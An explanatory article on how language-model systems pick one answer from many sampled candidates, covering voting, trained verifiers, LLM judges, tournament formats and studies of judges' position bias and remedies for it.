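# How reliably language models choose among candidate answers: order effects, ties and test results

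## How does a language model choose one answer from many?

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it usually draws each token at random from those it rates as likely. Two runs on the same question can therefore give different answers, and on a hard problem one may be right and the other wrong. Many systems use this variation by running the model several times on one problem and applying a rule to pick the answer the user sees. Each sampled answer is a candidate, and whatever picks among them is a selector. Best-of-N selection means sampling N candidates and returning the one the selector picks.

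Choosing one answer from many is a way of using extra computing power when a model answers, rather than during its training. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) distinguishes a sequential form, in which a model keeps reasoning about and revising one attempt, from a parallel form, in which it produces several attempts and something chooses among them. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) describes the developer's work with the parallel form. The company's researchers sampled independent thought processes and picked one without knowing the true answer. They could take the most common answer, ask a second language model to check the work, or apply a learned scoring function. A language model prompted to score or compare candidates is called a judge.

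### Why the pool is better than the answer

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of N candidates is correct is then 1 − (1 − p)^N, which *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) and other papers call coverage. With p = 0.2, ten tries include a correct answer 89% of the time, and twenty tries 99% of the time.

Coverage means only that a correct answer is somewhere in the pool. On hard problems it may be among dozens of wrong ones, and *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, compares selecting it to finding a needle in a haystack. In *LLM-as-an-Improver*, Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) distinguish generation, which determines which solutions are available, from verification, which determines which one the system returns. They measure selectors against oracle selection, a hypothetical selector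 that always picks the best candidate in the pool. A better selector can approach the oracle's performance but can't exceed it on the same pool. Only better candidates can raise that limit, since even the oracle fails when every candidate is wrong.

In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) measure the share of problems for which a correct candidate exists but the selector doesn't return one. This generation-verification gap equals Pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of K candidates is correct, minus the success rate, the share for which the selector returns a correct one.

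More sampling does not close this gap by itself. For example, the model with p = 0.2 might be paired with a selector that accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates, the selector accepts 18 of the 20 correct ones and 16 of the 80 wrong ones, so a system that returns any accepted candidate is right 18 times in 34, or 53% of the time. Drawing more candidates raises coverage towards 100% and makes it nearly certain that the selector will accept something, but the returned answer is still right only 53% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* derives the general pattern, in which an imperfect selector performs almost as well as a perfect one when there are few samples, but the system's accuracy reaches a ceiling when there are many.

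### Voting, trained verifiers and tests

The simplest selector is majority voting, which returns the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed it under the name self-consistency. The system samples many solutions in which the model reasons before answering, then discards the reasoning and counts the answers. The idea is that a hard problem usually has several valid ways to reach its one correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. Voting needs no extra model or training, but it only works for answers a program can count, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, since two essays will rarely match word for word. It also fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

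A trained verifier is a model that has learned from labelled solutions to score new ones. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes the basic method. A generator model writes solutions to training problems, and each solution is labelled correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, so one that reaches the right number through bad reasoning still counts as correct. A second model learns from these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For a new problem, the system samples 100 solutions and returns the one with the highest estimated probability.

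Verifiers that score whole answers are called outcome reward models. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, and the system combines the step scores into one, for instance by multiplying them or taking the lowest. *Step-level Verifier-guided Hybrid Test-Time Scaling for Large Language Models* (2025) traces process reward models to work at DeepMind in 2022. In 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, a large dataset of reasoning steps that people had labelled. Labelling by hand is expensive, and the later Math-Shepherd project generated its step labels automatically.

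When the candidate answers are programs, running them provides another kind of evidence. A unit test runs a program on a given input and compares the output with the expected one. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes code generation as particularly well suited to repeated sampling for this reason. Execution feedback is all the information a selector gets by running a program, including outputs, error messages and test results.

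New tasks often lack adequate tests, so some systems have a language model write them. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) describes one such method, CodeT. The model writes a batch of tests, and the system runs every candidate program on all of them, then groups the programs that pass and fail the same tests. Groups rank higher the more tests their programs pass and the more programs they contain, and the system returns a program from the top group. Group size matters because the tests may be wrong, and agreement among separately written programs is some evidence that those programs are right. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) compares several selection rules of this kind. Some favour the program that passes the most tests, while others favour the program whose behaviour agrees with that of the other candidates, which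 is close to majority voting on what programs do.

### Judges

A judge can work where these methods cannot. It reads the problem, one or more candidates and some instructions, then writes a verdict, often after some reasoning. The candidates may be essays or proofs, nobody has to collect labelled solutions, and the model that wrote the candidates can also judge them. Developers train some models specially for judging, but any capable chat model will follow a judging prompt. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that judges typically give discrete scores, such as whole numbers, so ties are more common than with reward models, which give continuous scores.

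The term "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which used such judges for a different purpose. The researchers wanted to know which of several chat assistants people would prefer, and they couldn't learn this from standard benchmarks, which had short, checkable answers. They wrote MT-Bench, 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups, and ran Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous assistants and vote for the better reply. Human votes are slow and expensive to gather, so they asked whether a strong language model could replace the voters. Their judge compared two answers or graded a single one. In some cases it also received a reference solution, which a selector doesn't have when nobody yet knows the answer.

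A judge's mistakes matter less when it ranks models than when it chooses an answer. If it misjudges a few of the 80 questions, and its mistakes do not all favour the same assistant, the better assistant can still rank higher. A selector handles one problem, so any mistake reaches the user directly. A selector's candidates are also harder to tell apart. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, point out that answers from different models differ in style and formatting, which can lead a judge to the right verdict for superficial reasons. A selector compares several answers from one model, which offer fewer such clues.

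*From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), calls judging pointwise when the judge sees one candidate at a time, pairwise when it sees two and listwise when it sees more. Pointwise judging of N candidates takes N calls to the model, and the system returns the candidate with the highest score. If all the candidates fit into one prompt, listwise judging takes a single call, in which the judge reads them all and picks a winner. Pairwise judging takes up to N(N − 1)/2 calls, one for each pair.

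The argument for making so many comparisons is that relative judgments are easier than absolute ones. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) gives the example of an optometrist, who shows patients two lenses and asks which is clearer rather than asking what their prescription should be. Two solutions may each sound plausible alone, but the step where they differ stands out when they are side by side. Zheng and colleagues likewise warned that grading answers singly may miss subtle differences, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. However, comparisons are subject to position bias, meaning that a judge may favour a candidate because of where it appears in the prompt.

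### Tournaments

A system that compares candidates in pairs needs a rule for combining the verdicts to choose a winner. In a round-robin tournament, every candidate is compared with every other, and the one with the best record wins. Zhou and colleagues give 1 point for a win and 0 for a loss. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and traces the scheme, now known as Copeland's method, to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on elections. *Joint Consistency* (2026) lists two alternatives to counting wins: Elo ratings, which go up or down after each match as in chess, and the Bradley–Terry model, which fits a strength to each candidate so that differences in strength predict which of two candidates wins.

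A knockout tournament pairs the candidates off, drops the losers and repeats until one remains. Every match removes one candidate, so N candidates need only N − 1 matches.

| Format | Candidates per call | Calls for N candidates | N = 5 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 1 | N | 5 | 100 |
| Pairwise, round-robin | 2 | N(N − 1)/2 | 10 | 4,950 |
| Pairwise, knockout | 2 | N − 1 | 4 | 99 |
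| Listwise | N | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table assumes one call per match, but many systems use more. Guan and Du decide each match by a vote among several judge prompts, each covering one aspect such as logical soundness, and they ask every question in both orders. With five aspects, a knockout among eight candidates takes 7 × 5 × 2 = 70 calls. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a league in which each candidate faces K randomly drawn opponents and the one with the highest average win rate wins. With 100 candidates and K = 10, this takes 1,000 calls, compared with 4,950 for a full round-robin.

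Chen and colleagues also proved how reliable a knockout can be under certain assumptions. Let p be the chance that a sampled candidate is correct. Let q, which must exceed one half, be the chance that the judge picks the correct member of any pair in which one is correct and one is not. If each match goes to the candidate that wins most of K independent comparisons, the probability of returning a wrong answer is at most

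(1 − p)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ · exp(−2K(q − 0.5)²),

where ⌈log₂ N⌉ is the number of rounds. The part before the plus sign is the chance that the pool holds no correct candidate, and the rest bounds the chance that a correct one loses along the way. With p = 0.4, N = 8, q = 0.75 and K = 40, the bound is 1.7% plus 2.0%, at a price of 280 comparisons. The weak spot is the word "any". A single persuasive wrong solution that the judge regularly prefers to a correct one violates the assumption, and asking again will mostly produce the same mistake. The league gets by on a different condition, that some correct solutions have a higher average win rate than every incorrect one, and this can hold even if the judge is consistently wrong about certain pairs.

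### Five candidates for one problem

Guan and Du illustrate comparison with a competition problem: in how many ways can the numbers 1 to 7 be arranged in a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, counting rotations and reflections as different? With the 7 in a fixed place, there are 8 ways. The 7 can go in seven places, so the answer is 56, and a solver who forgets to multiply by seven reports 8. As an invented example, suppose a model produces five candidates, A to E, with the answers 56, 8, 8, 56 and 8.

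A random choice among the five candidates has a 2 in 5 chance of being correct. Majority voting returns 8, which is wrong, because three of the five candidates gave that answer. Oracle selection returns A or D, the two correct candidates. A trained verifier or a pointwise judge succeeds if it gives its highest score to A or D, regardless of how it ranks the other three. A listwise judge succeeds if it picks A or D in its single call.

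A pairwise judge compares five candidates, A to E, in ten pairs. Six of the pairs set a correct candidate against a wrong one. Suppose the judge gets five of these right and errs once, preferring E to A. In the other four pairs, where both candidates give the same answer, suppose it prefers A to D, B to C, C to E and E to B. In a round-robin, A and D then have three wins each, E has two, and B and C have one each. The system returns A or D, both of which give the correct answer, 56.

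The same verdicts can make a knockout return the wrong answer. Suppose A meets D and B meets C in the opening round while E sits out. A and B go through. E beats A while B sits out, then beats B in the final, so the system returns 8. If the draw had opened with A against B and D against E, with C sitting out, both correct candidates would have gone through, and A would have won by beating C and then D. Guan and Du acknowledge that, in exchange for needing so few matches, a knockout may eliminate a strong candidate early after a difficult draw.

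### Top-1 accuracy and recovery

Two measures of a selector recur in research on judges, and Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, defines both. Top-1 accuracy is the share of problems on which the selector picks the best candidate in the pool. Recovery is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the selector achieves:

recovery = (selector − random) / (oracle − random),

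where each word stands for the average quality of the answers chosen in that way. A recovery of 0% equals random choice and 100% equals oracle selection.

In pools like the one above, random choice scores 0.4 and the oracle scores 1. A judge that returned 56 in seven out of ten such pools would have a recovery of (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 50%. Majority voting, which returns 8 every time, would have a recovery of (0 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = −67%, which is negative because it does worse than random choice.

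Top-1 accuracy and recovery can differ when quality is a matter of degree. Landesberg imagines four candidates of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, so a random choice averages about 0.74. A judge that picks the best candidate half the time and the runner-up otherwise has a top-1 accuracy of 50%, but its picks average 0.80, which gives a recovery of 37%. A judge that always picked the runner-up would have a recovery of −27%, because the runner-up's quality is below the average for a random choice.

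Zhou and colleagues use a similar formula, but set the zero point at the model's greedy answer instead of random choice. The greedy answer is the one the model gives when it always takes the most likely next token. They chose this baseline because greedy answers are often better than sampled ones. On their scale, a judge can beat random choice and still score below zero.

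## Does the order of the candidates change the judge's choice?

Reversing the order of two answers changes the judge's choice in about a tenth to well over half of pairs, depending on the judge and the material. This happens more often when the answers are close in quality, as several answers from one model usually are.

### The swap test

In a swap test, the judge reads a problem and two candidates and gives the position of the better one, 1 or 2. The tester then swaps the candidates, keeps the rest of the prompt the same, and asks again in a fresh call. Finally, the tester matches each chosen position to the candidate that held it.

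The judge compares candidates A and E from the earlier example twice, first with A in first place and then with the two swapped. If it answers "1" and then "2", it has chosen A both times, and the order made no difference. If it answers "1" both times, it has chosen A and then E. This is a flip towards first place, which researchers call primacy. Answering "2" both times is a flip towards last place, or recency. The flip rate counts both kinds. A judge that may also answer "equal" can also be inconsistent by calling a pair equal in one order and naming a winner in the other.

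Flips limit a judge's accuracy. If one candidate is correct and the other is not, a judge that flips is right in exactly one of the two orders. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that the judge's accuracies in the two orders therefore sum to one on flipped pairs, so it averages 50% on them. A judge that flips on 40% of pairs with one correct candidate can't average more than 80% accuracy, even if it is right about all the others.

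A judge may give different verdicts on identical prompts, so a flip doesn't prove that position was the cause. Setting the temperature (the amount of randomness in choosing tokens) to zero doesn't always prevent this. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran identical comparisons at temperature zero and found that two judges from different model families still changed some verdicts. The same assistant won overall in all ten reruns, whichever position its answers were in, so position did not cause the changes.

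A tester can separate position bias from random variation by repeating the original prompt as well as swapping the order of the answers. If position has no effect, the verdict should change about as often after a swap as after a repeat. Any extra changes after a swap come from position. Random changes also produce about as many flips towards first place as towards last, so a lopsided split suggests position bias. An even split doesn't rule it out, because a judge may favour first place on some pairs and last place on others.

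Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, a statistical method for combining conflicting verdicts, show why a single order is not enough. Their model gives each pair a number θ, which is positive if candidate A is preferable on merit, and each judge a number β, which is positive if the judge leans towards first place. Leaving ties aside, the logarithm of the odds that the judge picks A is

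2θ + 2β when A is in first place, and

2θ − 2β when A is in last place.

If the judge sees the candidates in only one order, a strong preference for A can't be distinguished from a strong preference for A's position. Testing both orders makes it possible to separate the two. Suppose a judge picks A 90% of the time when A comes first and 60% of the time when A comes last, which means odds of 9 and 1.5. Multiplying the odds cancels the effect of position. The square root of 9 × 1.5 is about 3.7, so on merit alone the judge would pick A 79% of the time. Dividing the odds cancels the effect of merit. The square root of 9 ÷ 1.5 is about 2.4, so if the candidates were evenly matched, the judge would pick whichever came first 71% of the time.

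### Position bias is not just randomness

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges in more than 150,000 evaluations. In each pair, the judges compared the work of one of about 40 models with a fixed baseline. The baseline was a small chat model's answer for the MT-Bench chat questions and a human's work for the software design tasks in the DevBench benchmark. The two candidates therefore came from different sources, unlike repeated samples from one model.

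The study uses three metrics:

- Repetition stability is the share of verdicts that match the judge's most common verdict when it receives the same prompt three times.
- Position consistency is the share of cases in which the same candidate wins in every order. For pairs without ties, it equals one minus the flip rate.
- Preference fairness gives the direction of the bias, from −1 if every pair flips towards first place to 1 if every pair flips towards last place. The published formula weights the two counts of flips by their shares of all flips, but this reduces to subtracting one count from the other and rescaling.

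For capable judges, randomness explains only a small part of the inconsistency when the answers are swapped. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o had a repetition stability of 1.00, so it almost never changed its verdict on an identical prompt. Its position consistency was 0.76, so swapping the answers changed the outcome for 24% of pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a stability of 0.97. With three repeats, this implies that two identical calls disagreed at most 6% of the time, compared with 38% after a swap. The weaker Claude 3 Haiku was noisier, and its identical calls disagreed up to 22% of the time, compared with 43% after a swap.

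The direction of the bias depended on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no net preference for either position on MT-Bench, with a fairness score of 0.01, but tended to favour the answer shown last on DevBench, with a score of 0.22. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent on only 23% of DevBench pairs, and its fairness score of 0.75 means that it chose the answer shown last in nearly all the others.

Shi and colleagues also tested listwise judging, with four judges and lists of three candidates. They rotated each list so that every candidate stood in every place once, and counted the judge as consistent only if the same candidate won all three times. Consistency was lower than for pairs:

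| Judge | Pairs | Lists of three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70% | 34% |

Some of this drop comes from the stricter test, since a judge choosing at random would be consistent on half of all pairs but on only one list in nine. The drop for GPT-3.5 Turbo is still large, and the model also failed to give a usable verdict 12% of the time. The experiment did not cover the longer lists that best-of-N selection often involves.

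Some measures can make newer models look almost free of position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) presented MT-Bench pairs to 21 judges in both orders and measured how far the win rate for one position was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, and reasoning and frontier models generally did best. However, flips towards the first position cancel flips towards the second in this measure, so a judge that flipped on 40 of 100 pairs, 20 in each direction, would score zero. *LLMAdBench* (2026) counted every changed verdict, using chat answers that contained advertising. Its eight judges changed their verdicts after a swap 31% of the time on average, and the most stable judge did so 24% of the time.

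### Summaries, and the place next to the article

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, first dealt with another strong influence on judges, the length of the text. Four language models each summarised 200 science articles that the Guardian published between July and October 2025. Among the first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. The models then revised their summaries to about a tenth of the article's length, and the longer summary won only 57% of the time.

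Four judges compared the revised summaries. Each article had four summaries, which make six pairs, and each judge compared 1,200 pairs in total. The judges compared every pair in both orders and had to name a winner each time. The researchers ran the experiment once with the article before the two summaries and once with the article after them. The table gives the rounded share of pairs on which the judge chose the same position, first or second, in both orders.

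| Judge | Position of the article | First place twice | Last place twice | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before | 52% | 1% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After | 7% | 26% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Before | 11% | 17% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | After | 10% | 36% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | Before | 15% | 12% | 27% |
| GPT-5-mini | After | 8% | 40% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Before | 19% | 6% | 25% |
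| GPT-OSS-120b | After | 11% | 12% | 24% |

In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the place next to the article. With the article at the end, all four judges flipped more often towards last place, although GPT-OSS-120b did so by only one percentage point. With the article at the start, three of the four flipped more often towards first place, while GPT-4o-mini still favoured last place. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed most, from mainly favouring last place to favouring first place almost every time it flipped.

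To see how many of these flips were due to chance, Zarei and colleagues sent identical prompts three times for 50 of the articles, with the article after the summaries. GPT-4o-mini changed about 2% of its forced-choice verdicts between runs and DeepSeek-V3.1 about 4%, so position accounts for nearly all of their flips. GPT-5-mini changed 13%, far below its flip rate of 49%. GPT-OSS-120b changed 15% and had a flip rate of 24%, so chance could account for more than half of its flips. This fits its nearly even split between first and last place.

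Judges do not always prefer the summary next to the article. Zhang and colleagues gave three judges 1,000 pairs of news summaries from an older dataset, SummEval, with the article at the start of the prompt and ties allowed. All three judges leaned towards the last summary, which was further from the article. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the last summary in both orders on 794 pairs, and the first in both orders on one. The counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Choosing the same position in both orders means choosing a different summary each time, so the flip rates were 80%, 30% and 11%.

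In the model above, the estimates of β were −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If the two summaries were evenly matched and ties were impossible, the judges would pick the one shown last 99%, 76% and 55% of the time. The range of plausible values for DeepSeek-V4-Flash includes no bias. All three estimates favor the last position, and judges with opposite biases appear only in the paper's simulations. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the judges' opposing biases cancel when their verdicts are combined.

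A judge's order bias on one task does not reliably predict its bias on another. GPT-4o-mini tended to favour the summary presented last in both studies of summaries, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the answer presented first on 21 of 29 questions. Anyone who relies on a judge needs to test it with the prompt and the kind of candidate they plan to use.

Position bias also leaves some pairs in a tournament without a consistent winner. Zarei and colleagues looked at all 800 groups of three summaries of the same article. All three pairs kept the same winner after a swap in only 117 to 365 of these groups, depending on the judge and layout. Within these groups, the verdicts almost always gave a coherent ranking. At most 1.7% of the groups formed a circle, in which one summary beat another, the other beat a third, and the third beat the first.

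### Does position decide when the judge sees little difference?

Zarei and colleagues propose that a judge falls back on the summaries' positions in the prompt when it has to choose one but cannot distinguish which is better. If so, one might expect the summaries to be more alike in flipped pairs, where the choice changes with the order, than in stable pairs, where it does not.

The summaries in flipped pairs were only slightly more alike than those in stable pairs. The researchers measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, on a scale where 1 means the closest possible match. The average was 0.876 for the 3,412 flipped pairs and 0.868 for the 6,188 stable ones, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. In three of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the flipped pairs were slightly less alike. Comparing the summaries' sentence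 structure gave a similar result, with 0.375 for flipped pairs and 0.371 for stable ones.

Zarei and colleagues argue that this is compatible with their explanation, because nearly all the pairs were close paraphrases and therefore hard to tell apart. That may be right, but then the similarity scores can't provide much support for their explanation either. Similarity is also a poor measure of quality, since two summaries may match almost word for word while one gets an important number wrong. Nobody rated the quality of the summaries, so the study can't show directly whether flips were most common when the summaries were closest in quality.

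Some support comes from a version of the experiment in which judges assessed four criteria separately and could answer "equal". The median rate of disagreement between the two orders was 43% for informativeness and 4% for fluency. Judges mostly called the summaries equally fluent in both orders, but they named a winner more often on informativeness, which required them to weigh which facts each summary had kept.

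Shi and colleagues report a strong relationship between position consistency and the gap in quality between candidates. However, they estimate the gap from the judge's own verdicts, counting an inconsistent pair as half a win for each side. If a judge changed its choice with the order on every pair, the estimated gap would be zero, however much the answers differed in quality. The estimated gap can never exceed half the share of consistent pairs, so some of the relationship is built into the calculation.

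Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, avoid this problem by changing the candidates. Their test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, they all come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which makes this set the closest match to best-of-N selection among these studies. A separate reward model gave the answers in the hard set scores that were closer together, and human experts took longer to compare them, at 10.4 minutes per pair rather than 7.3 in the easy set.

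Each judge compared all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, or 9,750 pairs per set. All 13 judges were less consistent on the hard set, and their average rate of inconsistency rose from 15% to 41%. Here are the results for four of them:

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set | Hard set, mathematics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% | 19% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% | 29% |
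| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 50% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% | 65% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a net position bias of only 0.2 percentage points on MT-Bench, yet it gave inconsistent verdicts on a quarter of the hard pairs. When Feng and colleagues generated the hard set with Qwen3-235B instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the inconsistency of the judge they tested barely changed, from 38.8% to 38.6%, so the difficulty wasn't specific to Flash's answers.

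These rates don't measure position bias alone, because they also include random changes of verdict and pairs that a judge rated equal in only one order. In a preliminary check on 1,120 pairs, inconsistency was 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B. With three possible verdicts, random changes alone can make at most two thirds of pairs inconsistent on average, so the order must have affected Llama 3 8B's verdicts.

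People's choices were also inconsistent, on 15% of easy pairs and 33% of hard ones in a sample of 50 questions. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different people, so these figures mainly reflect disagreement between people and are weak evidence of how order affects any one person.

They offer another explanation, situational preference, in which a judge may apply different standards each time it compares two answers to the same question. To test this, they had judges write a list of criteria once per question and use it for every comparison. This reduced inconsistency by 16%, so shifting standards seem to be part of the problem.

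Close quality is also only a partial explanation. DeepSeek-V3.1's flip rate rose from 33% to 53% when Zarei and colleagues moved the article, although the summaries, and any differences in quality between them, stayed the same. Both findings are consistent with the model from *BayesJudge*, in which a judge tends to flip when its position bias is stronger than its preference on merit. That preference is weaker when the candidates are similar, and a change of layout can strengthen the position bias.

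### Letting the judge answer "equal"

Judges may flip because they have to choose, so Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to their original prompt. Flips from one winner to the other became less common in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. But judges now often answered "equal" in one order and named a winner in the other, so total order disagreement, which counts both kinds of inconsistency, rose in six of the eight. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's flip rate fell from 27% to 13%, while its total disagreement rose from 27% to 39%.

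DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly used the new option, answering "equal" on only one of the 1,200 pairs when the article came first. Yet its disagreement rose from 53% to 70%. Just mentioning the option in the prompt seems to have strengthened its preference for the candidate shown first.

The researchers then combined the option with a second remedy, reflection. The judge first analyzed each summary separately, without choosing a winner. It then received both summaries with their analyses and compared the summaries on four criteria: factual consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. The analyses stayed the same when the summaries changed places. To separate the effects, the researchers tested judging by criterion with neither remedy, with each one alone and with both. The table shows total order disagreement, except in the last column, which gives the share of comparisons in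 which the same summary won in both orders.

| Judge, position of the article | Original forced choice | By criterion, neither remedy | "Equal" only | Reflection only | Both | Same winner twice, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, before | 28% | 74% | 45% | 62% | 36% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini, after | 46% | 82% | 61% | 63% | 36% | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini, before | 27% | 40% | 32% | 27% | 18% | 15% |
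| GPT-5-mini, after | 49% | 50% | 53% | 35% | 28% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, before | 25% | 33% | 19% | 41% | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, after | 24% | 34% | 22% | 39% | 12% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, before | 53% | 40% | 36% | 45% | 18% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, after | 33% | 38% | 48% | 31% | 13% | 29% |

Combining reflection with an "Equal" option gave the lowest disagreement of the four criterion-based versions in every row, 44% to 65% below the version with neither. Each remedy alone sometimes increased disagreement. For example, reflection alone raised GPT-OSS-120b's disagreement in both layouts.

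The reduction of 44% to 65% overstates how much the remedies improve on the original prompt, because it is measured against judging by criterion, which had itself increased disagreement in seven of the eight rows. Compared with the original forced choice, the full method reduced disagreement by about 21% to 66% in seven rows and increased it for GPT-4o-mini with the article first. This comparison is rough because the full method judges single criteria, while the original prompt judges overall quality.

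Much of the improvement came from judges answering "equal" instead of picking a winner. With both remedies, they answered "equal" in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner twice in only 9% to 29%, down from 47% to 76% under the original forced choice. A selector that must return one answer still has to choose between the candidates when the judge calls them equal in both orders.

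Greater consistency doesn't guarantee greater accuracy either. Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings to check the verdicts against. Feng and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy on questions with known correct preferences, and found that less consistent judges also tended to make more errors, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 13 judges. This correlation is useful for comparing judges, but a judge can also be consistently wrong. A judge that always picked the longer answer would pass every swap test in which the lengths differed, even when the shorter answer was better.

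## Do swapping, shuffling and repeated judging make the choice reliable?

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of candidates in both orders, and each pair has one correct candidate and one wrong one. On 60 pairs the judge picks the same candidate both times, and it is right on 48 of them (80%). On the other 40 its choice changes with the order, so it is right in exactly one of the two orders. A system that asks once per pair, in random order, gets 48 of the first 60 right and on average 20 of the other 40, for an average accuracy of 68%.

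Asking in both orders doubles the number of calls. If the system picks at random whenever the verdicts conflict, as Guan and Du's tournaments in effect do when votes are level, it still gets 48 + 20 pairs right, or 68%. The extra calls reveal which 40 choices are doubtful, but accuracy improves only if the system settles them by a method better than chance. A method that settled about 70% of them correctly would raise the total to 48 + 28, or 76%.

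More generally, if f is the flip rate and c is the accuracy of whatever settles the conflicts, asking in both orders adds f × (c − 0.5) to the accuracy of a single call in random order. The gain can't exceed half the flip rate, which is 20 points in this example but much less for a judge that rarely flips. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, showed 1,850 pairs in both orders to JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities instead of text. JEV flipped on 95 of them, or 5%, so even a perfect way of settling conflicts could add only 2.6 points. On about 4,500 other pairs, many with subtle errors or misleading style, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flipped only 2.0% of the time but chose the wrong answer about 9% of the time. Most of its mistakes were therefore the same in both orders, and swapping can't detect those.

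Using both orders, or a random one, protects against an unlucky arrangement. In the example, a fixed order could give an accuracy anywhere from 48% to 88%, depending on where the correct candidates appear in the flipped pairs. JEV showed a smaller order effect on 350 difficult pairs. It was right 81.9% of the time when the better answer came second and 75.5% when it came first.

### Leaving out the doubtful pairs

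Some researchers count a verdict only if both orders agree. In the example, this rule raises the reported accuracy from 68% to 80% without improving the judge, because it excludes the 40 pairs on which the judge does worst.

*Rehearse* (2026) applies the rule to judges that predict which changes to a machine-learning experiment will work. The rule reduced the spread between repeated runs of the evaluation from 5.1 to 1.7 percentage points, but the judges gave no verdict on order-sensitive pairs, which can be most of the pairs. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which tests judges that compare edited images, Qwen3.5 reversed its verdict on 60.9% of pairs after a swap, and on 10.5% when given the same prompt again.

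Missing verdicts may be acceptable when comparing two models over many questions, but a selector needs a way to handle the pairs the rule leaves undecided.

### Why repeating the same order does not remove bias

When judgments conflict, how much asking again helps depends on whether the candidate order changes between calls. For example, a judge might pick the correct candidate 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% of the time when it comes last. The table shows how often a majority vote among repeated calls to this judge would be right, assuming the calls vary independently.

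| Calls per pair | Correct candidate always first | Correct candidate always last | Average of these two | New random order for each call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 97% | 22% | 59% | 65% |
| 11 | Over 99% | 8% | 54% | 75% |

If the order stays fixed, repeated judging makes the judge's usual verdict for that order more likely to win a majority vote. That verdict is wrong when the correct candidate comes last, so extra calls make the result worse in those cases. If the correct candidate comes first in half the pairs and last in the other half, overall accuracy falls towards 50%. If the order is randomized for each call, every call has a 60% chance of being right. The bias then favours the correct candidate in some calls and the wrong one in others, so a majority vote can average it out.

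In Zhang and colleagues' model from the previous section, the average over the two orders always favours the candidate that the judge prefers on merit, however strong the position bias is. But a stronger bias brings the average closer to 50%, so the vote needs more calls. If a judge always picks the candidate shown first, the average is exactly 50% and more calls don't help. Shuffling also can't correct a judge that prefers the wrong candidate on merit.

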